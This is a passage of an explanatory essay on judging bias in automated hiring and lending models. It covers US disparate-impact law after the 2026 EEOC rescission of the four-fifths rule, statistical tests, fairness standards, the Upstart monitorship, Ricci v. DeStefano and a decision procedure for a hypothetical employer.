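On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department told the EEOC that the guidelines were unconstitutional. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the department's Office of Legal Counsel argues that holding employers liable for unequal results, regardless of their likely intent, pushes them to make decisions based on race. Its main example is the firefighters' exam in *Ricci v. DeStefano*.

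The office would keep disparate-impact claims only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination, and it sets three conditions:

- The employer's defence is easy to meet. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements count as related to the job unless they have no plausible connection with it.
- The claimant must prove that the specific practice caused the gap.
- The claimant must identify an alternative that has a smaller gap and works equally well, taking its cost into account.

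Given the last condition, the opinion would let the hypothetical employer refuse the vendor's improved version of the tool because it costs $15,000 more a year, without giving a court reason to suspect discrimination.

The opinion never mentions the four-fifths figure. It focuses on the guidelines' requirement that an employer whose selection method had an adverse impact prove the method's value in a validation study. The office counts between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation for such a study, depending on its type. The office also objects that nearly every hiring process has a disparate impact on some group. The four-fifths rule partly answered this objection, because employers could use it to tell which gaps the agencies would usually ignore.

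Part of the office's argument relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision about voting rights. The office extends that decision to employment, which the Court did not do, and federal courts don't have to agree with the office. In *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), Crowell & Moring advises employers that the office's opinion lacks the force of law and that they can still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII, but the firm expects defendants to use the opinion's arguments in court.

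The EEOC rescinded the Uniform Guidelines on 8 December 2026. WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the commission voted the same day to stop collecting annual figures on the race and sex of large employers' staff. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the vote on the guidelines was 2–1 and confirms that the rescission covered the four-fifths rule.

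The vote doesn't change Title VII, so disparate-impact claims remain available unless Congress removes them or the courts strike them down or narrow them. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't cover age discrimination claims, because the Constitution treats age differently from race. The Labor Department has its own copy of the guidelines for federal contractors, the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026. President Trump had already revoked the executive order that was the main basis for that copy.

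Employers therefore still face most of the risk, but with less reassurance. A firm with a ratio of 0.85 could once cite a federal rule under which the agencies would generally take no action against it. The EEOC is now even less likely to pursue the firm, but a rejected applicant can still sue, and the firm can no longer cite a current EEOC rule to argue that its gap is too small to matter.

### Statistical significance gives different answers

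The four-fifths rule and a significance test can disagree in either direction.

Suppose a small site advances 18 of 60 applicants from group A and 9 of 40 from group B. The rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the ratio is 0.75 and the site fails the four-fifths rule. But the z-score for the difference is only 0.8, far below the 2.0 needed for statistical significance. If one more person from group B had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.83, enough to pass.

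A large firm advances 30% of 60,000 applicants from group A and 28% of 40,000 from group B. Its ratio of 0.93 passes easily, but z is 6.8, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. If group B had advanced at group A's rate, 800 more of its applicants would have advanced, compared with 3 at the small site.

The four-fifths rule is especially unreliable at sites with few applicants. If a tool advances both groups at the same underlying rate of 27%, one group's rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's in about half of all batches of 60 and 40 applicants. With 600 and 400 applicants, this happens about 3 or 4% of the time. A company that uses this tool at 50 branches, each with 60 and 40 applicants, should expect about 25 branches to fail the rule.

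Significance tests have the opposite weakness, since they can flag trivial gaps at very large firms. American courts have disagreed about whether a claimant must also show practical significance, meaning a gap big enough to matter. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court considered a drug test that Black police officers failed slightly more than 1% of the time and white officers well under 1%. The city pointed out that it met the four-fifths rule, but the court held that a statistically significant gap was enough for the first step of the officers' claim.

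An organisation could investigate only gaps that are both large and statistically significant. This would prevent false alarms at small sites, but it would also leave the large firm's 800 missing people uninvestigated and make it nearly impossible for a small employer to fail. Investigating gaps that meet either condition catches more real problems but produces more false alarms, which is tolerable if the only consequence is an inquiry.

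### Selection rates or rejection rates

The Boston case also shows that a ratio depends on which outcome the employer counts. Black and white officers both passed about 99% of the time, so the ratio of their pass rates was close to 1, even though Black officers failed several times as often.

The agencies had noticed this problem by 1979. They gave the example of an employer whose policy of rejecting anyone with an arrest record disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other white applicants. The ratio of selection rates is 0.94, but the agencies said they would still treat the policy as having an adverse impact, because Hispanic applicants were two and a half times as likely to be disqualified and the figures came from a large sample.

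The table divides the lower rate by the higher one each time. Its last row uses the employer's strict cut-off from the earlier comparison.

| Case | Selection rates | Ratio | Rejection rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest records | 96% and 90% | 0.94 | 4% and 10% | 0.40 |
| Hypothetical employer | 30% and 23% | 0.77 | 70% and 77% | 0.91 |
| Employer's strict cut-off | 10% and 6.7% | 0.67 | 90% and 93.3% | 0.96 |

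In every row, switching from selection rates to rejection rates moves the ratio to the other side of 0.80. When nearly everyone succeeds, the ratio of selection rates can meet the four-fifths rule even if rejection rates differ widely. If 96% of one group passes a check, another group can meet the rule with a rejection rate of 23%, almost six times the first group's 4%. A bank that tested its fraud detection by comparing the shares of customers it did not flag would almost never fail the rule.

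The gap in percentage points and the z statistic are the same size whether they are calculated from selection rates or rejection rates. The ratio can differ, so an organisation that prefers to use one should also calculate it for the rarer outcome and decide in advance which ratio it will act on. For a fraud system or a background check, the share of people who lose something is usually the better measure of harm.

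### Loan prices and life insurance

A loan price or a credit score has no selection rate. Fair-lending analysts often use the standardised mean difference instead:

d = (average for group A − average for group B) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the prices or scores vary among all borrowers. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but only for researchers who had no better guide in their own field.

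Suppose borrowers in group A pay 12% interest on average and similar borrowers in group B pay 12.5%. If the lender's rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, Cohen's d is 0.1, which is less than "small". If the standard deviation is 1 point, d is 0.5, or "medium". Either way, a borrower from group B with a $10,000 loan pays about $50 more interest in the first year. Standardising lets us compare scores on different scales, but it is a poor way to judge differences in money, which already has a meaningful scale.

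A small d can also mean a large gap at a cut-off. The hypothetical employer's two groups differ by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which Cohen would call small, yet the impact ratio falls to 0.67 at the strict cut-off.

In September 2023, Colorado's insurance regulator proposed a threshold in percentage points for life insurance approvals. Its draft rule would have insurers estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates. If the gap between a minority group and white applicants was statistically significant and at least 5 percentage points, the insurer would have to test which of its outside data sources contributed to it. For premiums, the draft set the threshold at a 5% difference. The regulator issued these figures for comment, so an insurer should look for a final rule before relying on them.

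Crossing 5 points under the draft therefore triggers an inquiry and doesn't by itself prohibit the insurer's model. Applied to hiring purely for comparison, the Colorado test would disagree with the others in several cases:

| Case | Ratio below 0.80? | z of 2 or more? | Significant gap of at least 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small site (30% and 22.5%) | Yes | No | No |
| Hypothetical employer (30% and 23%) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
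| Employer's strict cut-off (10% and 6.7%) | Yes | No | No |
| Large firm (30% and 28%) | No | Yes | No |

A threshold set in percentage points is lenient when few people succeed. A firm that advances 4% of one group and nobody from another has a gap of only 4 points, which falls below a 5-point threshold. Errors in estimating race can also shrink the measured gap. In the earlier example, random errors halved the hypothetical employer's measured gap to 3.5 points, which would have put it below Colorado's threshold.

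### Technical standards

Technical standards do not provide an accepted limit. TR 24027, a 2021 technical report on bias in AI systems from the international bodies ISO and IEC, describes sources of bias and ways to measure it, but a technical report contains no requirements. Their TS 12791, from 2024, covers methods of reducing unwanted bias in systems that classify cases or predict numbers.

IEEE 7003-2024, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, is closer to a procedure. Under it, an organisation identifies the people a system could affect, examines whether the data represents them, and records its decisions about bias in a "bias profile" that it maintains throughout the system's life. None of these documents sets a maximum gap for all systems, so two employers with ratios of 0.77 and 0.95 could follow the same standard equally well.

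The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases but doesn't specify an acceptable gap. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a standard on managing bias, draft prEN 18283, to support the Act. Once the European Commission formally cites such a standard, regulators presume that a provider that follows it meets the legal duties the standard covers. That presumption wouldn't protect an employer from a rejected applicant's claim under equality law, which is separate from the Act.

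The standards sensibly set no universal limit, since they have to cover both hospital triage and film recommendations. But the developer or deployer then chooses the limit, and both have an interest in a lenient one. An employer can at least ask its vendor which measure and limit it chose, when it chose them, and why.

### The case for a fixed number

The main advantage of a fixed threshold is predictability. In the British *Seymour-Smith* case, employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this requirement, a ratio of 0.89. The European Court of Justice said in 1999 that these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference. A year later, most of the judges in the House of Lords decided that the difference was considerable enough, given that it had persisted for years. The government still won because it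 could justify the rule. With a fixed threshold, both sides would have known before the case began whether the difference was large enough.

Setting the threshold before the test also makes it harder to rationalize a poor result afterward. If the employer wrote down a minimum of 0.80, a manager who wants to keep a tool that scored 0.77 has to give a reason openly and get someone else to accept it.

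Numbers can reveal a pattern that individual complaints don't. In the EEOC's debate over workforce data, Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal cited a waste company accused of routinely rejecting qualified women as garbage truck drivers. According to WGAU, the company's reports showed it had employed one woman among roughly 50 employees over four years.

### The case against

Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, argued in the same debate that employers who expect scrutiny of their figures have an incentive to "manage those numbers". The objection is strongest when a small adjustment is enough to cross the threshold. The hypothetical employer could raise its ratio from 0.77 to exactly 0.80 by advancing 4 more people from group B, qualified or not, while the other 24 would still be missing. It could also get above 0.80 by rejecting 8 more people from group A, which would help nobody in group B.

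Lucas used the argument to justify collecting less data, but it doesn't require that conclusion. Never calculating the ratio prevents an employer from manipulating it, but also from finding a fault in its tool. It is better to report the head counts and true positive rates beside the ratio, because an adjustment that improves only one of these measures is then easier to spot.

Passing the test can also be falsely reassuring. At a ratio of exactly 0.80, the employer would still advance 24 fewer people from group B than it would at equal rates. Over ten such vacancies, that is 240 people, and no one would be required to investigate the gap.

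The main problem with using a single threshold is that it doesn't reflect what people lose. The four-fifths rule applies the same threshold to gaps in rates of hospital admission and gaps in rates of well-written chatbot replies. A hospital has good reason to investigate a much smaller gap, and to check how ill the rejected patients were before looking at any ratio.

Most of these problems are worse when a threshold determines whether an organisation may use a system than when it triggers an inquiry. The hypothetical employer could investigate whenever the ratio falls below 0.90, or whenever at least 20 fewer people from a group advance than would at equal rates. Neither figure has special authority, and an employer with more at stake should choose stricter ones. The large firm's ratio of 0.93 wouldn't trigger an inquiry, but its shortfall of 800 people would. The small site's ratio of 0.75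 would also trigger one. Chance is a likely explanation there, so the inquiry could begin with someone reading the 31 rejected applications from group B.

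## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Suppose the hypothetical employer now knows roughly where its gap comes from. It can hide applicants' names and buy a better version of the tool, but people from group B will probably still advance less often than people from group A. Somebody has to decide whether the employer may use the tool anyway.

### Residual, tolerable and acceptable risk

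Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has taken its precautions. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it similarly. A residual risk can be trivial or severe, so calling a risk residual doesn't mean it is acceptable.

An acceptable risk is one that the people deciding are content to leave as it is. Safety specialists often distinguish it from a tolerable risk, which people put up with for some benefit as long as somebody monitors it and reduces it when they can. For example, a gap that comes entirely from a licence the job requires may be acceptable, but one that comes from a tool overlooking good applicants from group B may be tolerable only for the three months the vendor needs to fix the fault.

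Risk appetite is the amount of risk an organisation is willing to take to pursue its aims. NIST uses a similar term, risk tolerance, for an organisation's readiness to bear a risk to achieve its objectives. A retailer with a large risk appetite may open a shop in an unpromising town, and if the shop fails, the retailer loses its own money. But if its hiring tool fails, much of the loss falls on applicants, and the retailer's risk appetite is irrelevant to how much risk they should have to accept.

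### What NIST and the AI Act leave open

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) deliberately doesn't prescribe a level of risk tolerance. It tells organisations to follow existing law and professional guidelines, and to define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves where there are none. It does recommend safely stopping deployment in extreme cases, such as when severe harm is already occurring. The framework is under revision, and now carries a notice that the White House has told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

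The EU's AI Act goes further, but only for providers of high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, a provider must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them as far as "technically feasible" through design, and test the system against metrics and thresholds that it defined beforehand. The residual risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't specify who judges it or by what standard. It also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it may not cover a cut-off that an employer chose badly.

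*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) examined an earlier draft of the Act that required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". European rules on medical devices had used the same phrase, and the Commission had insisted that it ruled out considering cost. Since a manufacturer can always add one more precaution, the bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew where to stop. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

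Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's draft, which required risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and had providers consult experts and outsiders where relevant. The final text kept the Parliament's phrase "technically feasible" but dropped "reasonably" and the consultation. Fraser and Bello y Villarino's worry that companies would stop reducing risks wherever it suited them therefore still applies. Ebers (2024) criticises the Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis. The word "acceptable" may leave room for one, but the Act gives providers no guidance on whose benefits to count.

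### Four ways to decide

The vendor's improved version of the tool is a good test of the main approaches. It costs $15,000 more a year, or $10,000 after the saving in expected losses, and it advances about 100 more qualified people from group B.

A cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's gains and losses to find the option with the best total. It assumes that all these gains and losses can be measured on one scale and that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. It is very useful because it stops people from ignoring what they give up for safety. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that nobody drives everywhere at five kilometres an hour, even though lower speed limits prevent accidents.

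Under this analysis, however, the employer should not buy the improved tool, which is an odd result. Each vacancy still goes to only one person, so other applicants lose whatever pay people from group B gain. These amounts cancel out, leaving the employer's $10,000 as a net cost. An analyst could give more weight to gains for a disadvantaged group, but then the choice of weight would determine the answer.

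Engineers often use a stricter rule, that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An organisation must take every precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The premise is that whoever creates a risk for other people should be willing to spend more on reducing it than the reduction is worth. Here the employer would pay $100 for each extra qualified person who advances. The total is about 15% of the $67,000 in staff time that the tool saves over ten vacancies. That is not grossly disproportionate, so the employer should pay for the precaution.

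Fraser and Bello y Villarino favour ALARP for AI because it calls for caution when there is doubt. But "grossly disproportionate" has no fixed meaning, and the organisation that pays for the precautions usually decides when to stop. The rule can also approve a system that does great harm if every remaining precaution is extremely expensive, so somebody still has to decide whether the system's benefits justify the risk.

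A third approach compares the tool with the people it replaces. If recruiters who read every application had an impact ratio of 0.70, the tool's 0.77 would be an improvement, and returning to them would leave group B worse off. This is a strong objection to banning a tool just because it has a gap between groups. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers even though its own analysis had also found bias in their decisions.

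But the recruiters' record may have been unlawful, and doing better than the recruiters doesn't justify refusing a version that would reach 0.87. A tool with a better average can also treat some people, such as older women, worse than the recruiters did, and a tool that many employers share can reject the same person at all of them. NIST says managing the risks of such a system requires some human baseline, but admits that this is hard to arrange because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. Many employers have also never measured their recruiters' bias.

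The employer can also ask whether it could justify its decision to the people who bear the risk. Contractualist moral philosophers hold that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. They compare individual complaints instead of adding them up. To justify keeping its current tool, the employer would have to tell a qualified applicant from group B that it knew the tool overlooked people like her and that the improved version cost $10,000 more. Applicants from group A would face stiffer competition under the improved version, but they aren't entitled to have the tool overlook their rivals.

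This approach best explains why the $10,000 doesn't settle the matter. But people disagree about what is reasonable, and an employer that only imagines the applicants' answers will tend to imagine convenient ones. The approach also doesn't account well for how many people have a complaint, since a thousand moderate complaints may matter more than one slightly stronger one. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want affected groups to have a real say in what counts as acceptable, though they note that civil society groups often lack the money and influence to help write technical standards.

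An employer can combine these approaches. It could set its absolute limits by what it can justify to applicants, use ALARP to decide how much to spend on repairs, and use cost-benefit analysis only for choices that wrong nobody. The human baseline is most useful for deciding what to do until the repairs are finished.

### Whether profit can offset a wrong

Applicants who lose an interview because of their names get none of the $67,000 that the tool saves. Economists sometimes defend such a change by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. But the employer isn't offering compensation and would have trouble working out whom to pay.

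A better defence is that applicants share in the savings, perhaps because cheaper hiring lets the employer answer sooner or fill more posts. If people in group B really get these benefits, they should count. But the savings come from having software read the applications, and a tool that isn't given names would save just as much time, so the savings don't justify keeping the biased tool.

The decision is harder when the benefit and the wrong are difficult to separate. Suppose a hospital's triage system gets seriously ill patients treated sooner in every group, but underestimates how ill some patients are because of how they describe pain. Switching it off immediately could lead to deaths, including among the patients whose illness it underestimates. The benefit to patients may give the hospital good reason to keep the system running while doctors recheck those patients, but the hospital's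 own profit does not strengthen that reason.

Cost still matters in deciding how much precaution to demand. Nobody could reasonably expect an employer to spend $1 million to give one more person an interview. Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote guidance on medical devices that similarly allows a manufacturer to consider whether a precaution would make a device too expensive to sell, but not to use cost to excuse an unnecessary risk.

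### Business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives

Some of the same questions come up in American employment law when an employer has to defend a practice that causes a gap between groups as job-related and a business necessity. The employer doesn't have to prove that the business would fail without the practice, so the standard is less strict than the word "necessity" suggests.

Even then, the employer can lose if it refuses a less discriminatory alternative. Developers of predictive models can search for alternatives automatically by training many versions with different variables and settings and comparing their gaps. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that this can work because there are often many equally accurate ways to select people, some with a larger disparate impact than others. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

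*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that an equally accurate model with a smaller gap almost always exists. It concludes that the law should require companies that develop or deploy models in areas covered by civil rights law to make a reasonable search for one. This gives the work to the companies that have the data, since a rejected applicant can't retrain a vendor's model. But companies may not be able to find such a model at a sensible cost even if it exists, so the effect of the requirement depends heavily on what counts as a reasonable search.

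An employer that rents its tool can't retrain the model either. It can ask what alternatives the vendor tried, compare vendors, and change the parts it controls, such as an instruction to prefer applicants without career gaps.

### Two equally accurate models

Suppose the vendor has trained a second model and tries it on the employer's 1,000 stored applications.

| | Current model | Second model |
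|---|---|---|
| Qualified people advanced | 150 from A, 70 from B | 143 from A, 77 from B |
| Unqualified people advanced | 30 from A, 22 from B | 29 from A, 23 from B |
| Selection rates | 30% and 23% | 28.7% and 25% |
| Impact ratio | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Correct decisions | 708 of 1,000 | 708 of 1,000 |

The recruiter receives 272 applications with either model, 220 of them from qualified people. The employer loses nothing by switching, so it can hardly claim to need the current model.

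The second model would advance seven fewer qualified people from group A, and they might object. But as far as anyone can tell, they are no better qualified than the seven people from group B who would advance instead. The current model overlooks 50% of qualified people in group A and 56% in group B, while the second overlooks about 52% of each. That is a good reason to prefer the second model, and the employer could give that reason to either group.

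The employer should first check that the improvement isn't luck. If the two models disagree about 32 people in group A and 20 in group B, the 95% interval for the reduction in the gap runs from about 0.5 to 6.2 percentage points. That interval is too optimistic if the vendor tried 100 models on these same applications and offered the one with the smallest gap. A fair test compares the two models on applications that nobody used in the search.

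### The Upstart monitorship

In practice, alternative models are rarely exactly as accurate as the original. The best-documented dispute over how much accuracy a company should give up involves the lending platform Upstart, whose models use unconventional data, including where borrowers studied. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that using education data penalised people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the findings, but that December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model as an independent monitor.

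Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the last of four reports, says the monitor found no quantitative evidence that individual variables were acting as close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age. But the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the comparison group's. Under the monitor's method, this gap triggered a search for alternatives but did not prove that anyone had broken the law.

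The monitor judged accuracy by Upstart's own error score, which covers both defaults and early repayments. The score varies with the data used to check it, and its standard error was 10 points. The monitor therefore proposed that Upstart adopt a fairer model if its average error was no more than 10 points worse. Relman Colfax had described two candidates in 2022:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
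| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in accepted loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | At least 0.90 |

Model 2 met the monitor's standard and Model 4 didn't. The profit figures assume that Upstart's existing model predicted borrowers' behaviour perfectly, which the monitor knew to be false. Model 2 was about as good as the original at predicting defaults, so most of the lost accuracy was presumably in predicting early repayment. This matters to borrowers because a model that missed more defaults could leave them with debts they couldn't pay.

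The monitor also tested whether small differences in the error score persist over time. It trained a simplified baseline and a fairer alternative on loans from before December 2018. The alternative scored 8.9 points worse than the baseline on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The test had flaws. For example, the monitor had used later loans to decide which variables to remove.

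Upstart objected to the 10-point margin. It runs two models on the same data and measures the difference between them directly, so it argued that the uncertainty in each model's own score doesn't matter if one model is reliably worse. It also said that its business depends on making the most accurate predictions possible, because lenders and investors supply the money. The monitor replied that a reliable difference can still be too small to matter.

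Upstart has the better statistical argument. Comparing models on the same borrowers is more precise, for the same reason that comparing matched copies of a résumé is. The monitor's margin is also odd because it shrinks from 10 points to about 5 if Upstart checks its model on 15 portions of data instead of 5, even though nothing about the business has changed.

The monitor is more persuasive about the consequences. Developers build the original model to do well on one score, so a fairer model will usually do slightly worse on it. The monitor found such losses common, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that an equally accurate alternative almost always exists. A company that insists on matching the original score will rarely adopt a fairer model, and the search for one risks becoming "window-dressing". A company would do better to base the loss it allows on losses it already accepts.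 For example, some lenders don't rebuild a model until its accuracy has fallen by more than 5%, and they would struggle to justify rejecting a model that reduces a racial gap because of a smaller loss.

Courts haven't settled which alternatives qualify. Relman Colfax found that some require an alternative to be "equally effective", while others ask only whether it would serve the company's legitimate needs. One court said that "equally effective" means comparable, not identical. In 1991 another court declined to decide whether a more expensive alternative could ever qualify, and the hypothetical employer faces that same question with the $15,000 version.

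The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on this point, though Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations. In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), an Upstart executive said that the company's own measures achieved the same fairness objectives, a claim the monitor had not verified.

Lenders have had less legal reason to search since July 2026, when the federal credit rule dropped disparate impact (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule in October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Rouzer's organisation, the National Consumer Law Center,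 is helping to represent them.

### Ricci v. DeStefano and risky repairs

Closing a gap can itself be unlawful, depending on how and when an employer does it. In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, held two promotion exams for firefighters. About 58% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed the lieutenant exam, a ratio of 0.54, and no Black candidate scored high enough on either exam for an immediate promotion. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had expected promotion then sued and won.

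The Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. It held that an employer that discards results because of race commits disparate treatment unless it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The ratio of 0.54 wasn't enough, because the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller gap.

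If groups A and B differ by race, the hypothetical employer would therefore take a risk by cancelling a finished shortlist for having too few people from group B. Setting a lower cut-off for group B would be worse, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

Changes that apply the same rule to everyone are safer. The employer can hide names or drop a requirement that the job doesn't need. To reconsider people the tool has already rejected, a recruiter can reread applications from both groups that fell just below the cut-off. Choosing the second model before the next vacancy opens is probably safer than changing results afterwards, because the Court said employers may consider how to design a fair test before they give it. But the Court wasn't considering an employer that picks a model by comparing several models' racial results,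 so the employer should take legal advice.

### A decision procedure for the hypothetical employer

Suppose the second model's advantage disappears on new applications, leaving the vendor's improved version as the only alternative. The employer starts with limits on harm, which it writes down before looking at any savings:

- The tool must not mark anyone down for a protected characteristic or for a signal of one, such as a name.
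- The job must need whatever else causes the gap.
- The employer must adopt a workable alternative with a smaller gap unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to what applicants would gain.
- A person with authority to reverse a rejection must reread the application if the applicant asks.

The current tool fails the first limit because the matched-input test found a 2-point advantage for names typical of group A. It also fails the third because the improved version is affordable, and no saving can make up for either failure.

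The employer might then set commercial limits, requiring that the tool save more than the employer is likely to lose from using it and that no plausible loss bankrupt the business. The tool saves $67,000 a year before subtracting its cost, and the estimated losses ranged from $4,550 to $70,400, so it may not be worth having. The employer also has only $2 million in reserves and insurance, so it would need more cover against a $3 million lawsuit even if the tool met every limit on harm.

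| Decision | When to choose it |
|---|---|
| Deploy | The tool meets both sets of limits |
| Repair | It fails a limit, and a known change would fix the failure |
| Restrict | It is safe enough for a smaller role, such as sorting applications that a recruiter will read anyway |
| Withdraw | It fails a limit, and neither a repair nor a smaller role would be enough |

The hypothetical employer should repair the tool and restrict its use in the meantime. It should hide applicants' names immediately and order the improved version. Until that version arrives, the tool should not reject anyone near the cut-off without a recruiter's agreement. For each vacancy, reading the 200 highest-scoring rejected applications takes about 33 hours and costs about $1,300.

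The improved version should advance 30% of group A and 26% of group B, for a ratio of 0.87. That is still below the 0.90 threshold this employer could set for investigating. Staff should reread a sample of applications with the names removed and check that the job requires the qualities they are rating. If a smaller share of group B still turns out to be qualified, the employer can accept the remaining gap. If the difference shrinks, the first ratings were probably biased and the tool needs more work.

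Two people should sign the decision, and either should be able to refuse. One is the head of hiring, who wants the tool and will have to run it. The other is a senior manager who answers for legal compliance and whose pay doesn't depend on the savings. The vendor can supply evidence but shouldn't sign. Before they decide, the employer should ask several people from group B for written comments and attach the comments unedited. In a small firm where the owner would fill both roles, an outsider should take the second.

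The employer should record the versions of the model and instructions, the cut-off, the test results with head counts and intervals, and the date it set each limit. It should also record any dissent and every alternative it considered, with what each would have cost and why the employer rejected it. The cost calculations should be part of this record, although medical device makers were told to keep theirs separate. A claimant may later obtain the record, so the signatories should give only reasons they would be willing to defend.

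The employer should stop using the tool immediately if the vendor changes the model without notice, a new matched test finds a reliable penalty, or the recruiter has stopped reading the applications near the cut-off. One bad ratio should lead only to an inquiry, since it may be due to chance. The compliance manager needs the power to switch the tool off without asking the head of hiring, and the employer needs enough spare staff time to read applications by hand.

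The test will often be inconclusive. The interval for the current tool's ratio runs from 0.62 to 0.95. If the employer collected applications for ten vacancies and the rates stayed the same, the interval would narrow to between 0.72 and 0.82, which still includes 0.80. After waiting a year, the employer would still not know whether the tool passes the four-fifths rule.

The employer should decide in advance what to do if the result is inconclusive, based on how serious the harm would be and whether it could be undone. If the tool selects candidates for interview and a recruiter rereads applications near the cut-off, the employer could approve it for three more vacancies and run more matched copies and reread more rejections during that time. A hospital allocating beds should treat an inconclusive result as a failure until it has better evidence. Any approval needs an expiry date, after which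 the tool stays off unless both signatories sign again.
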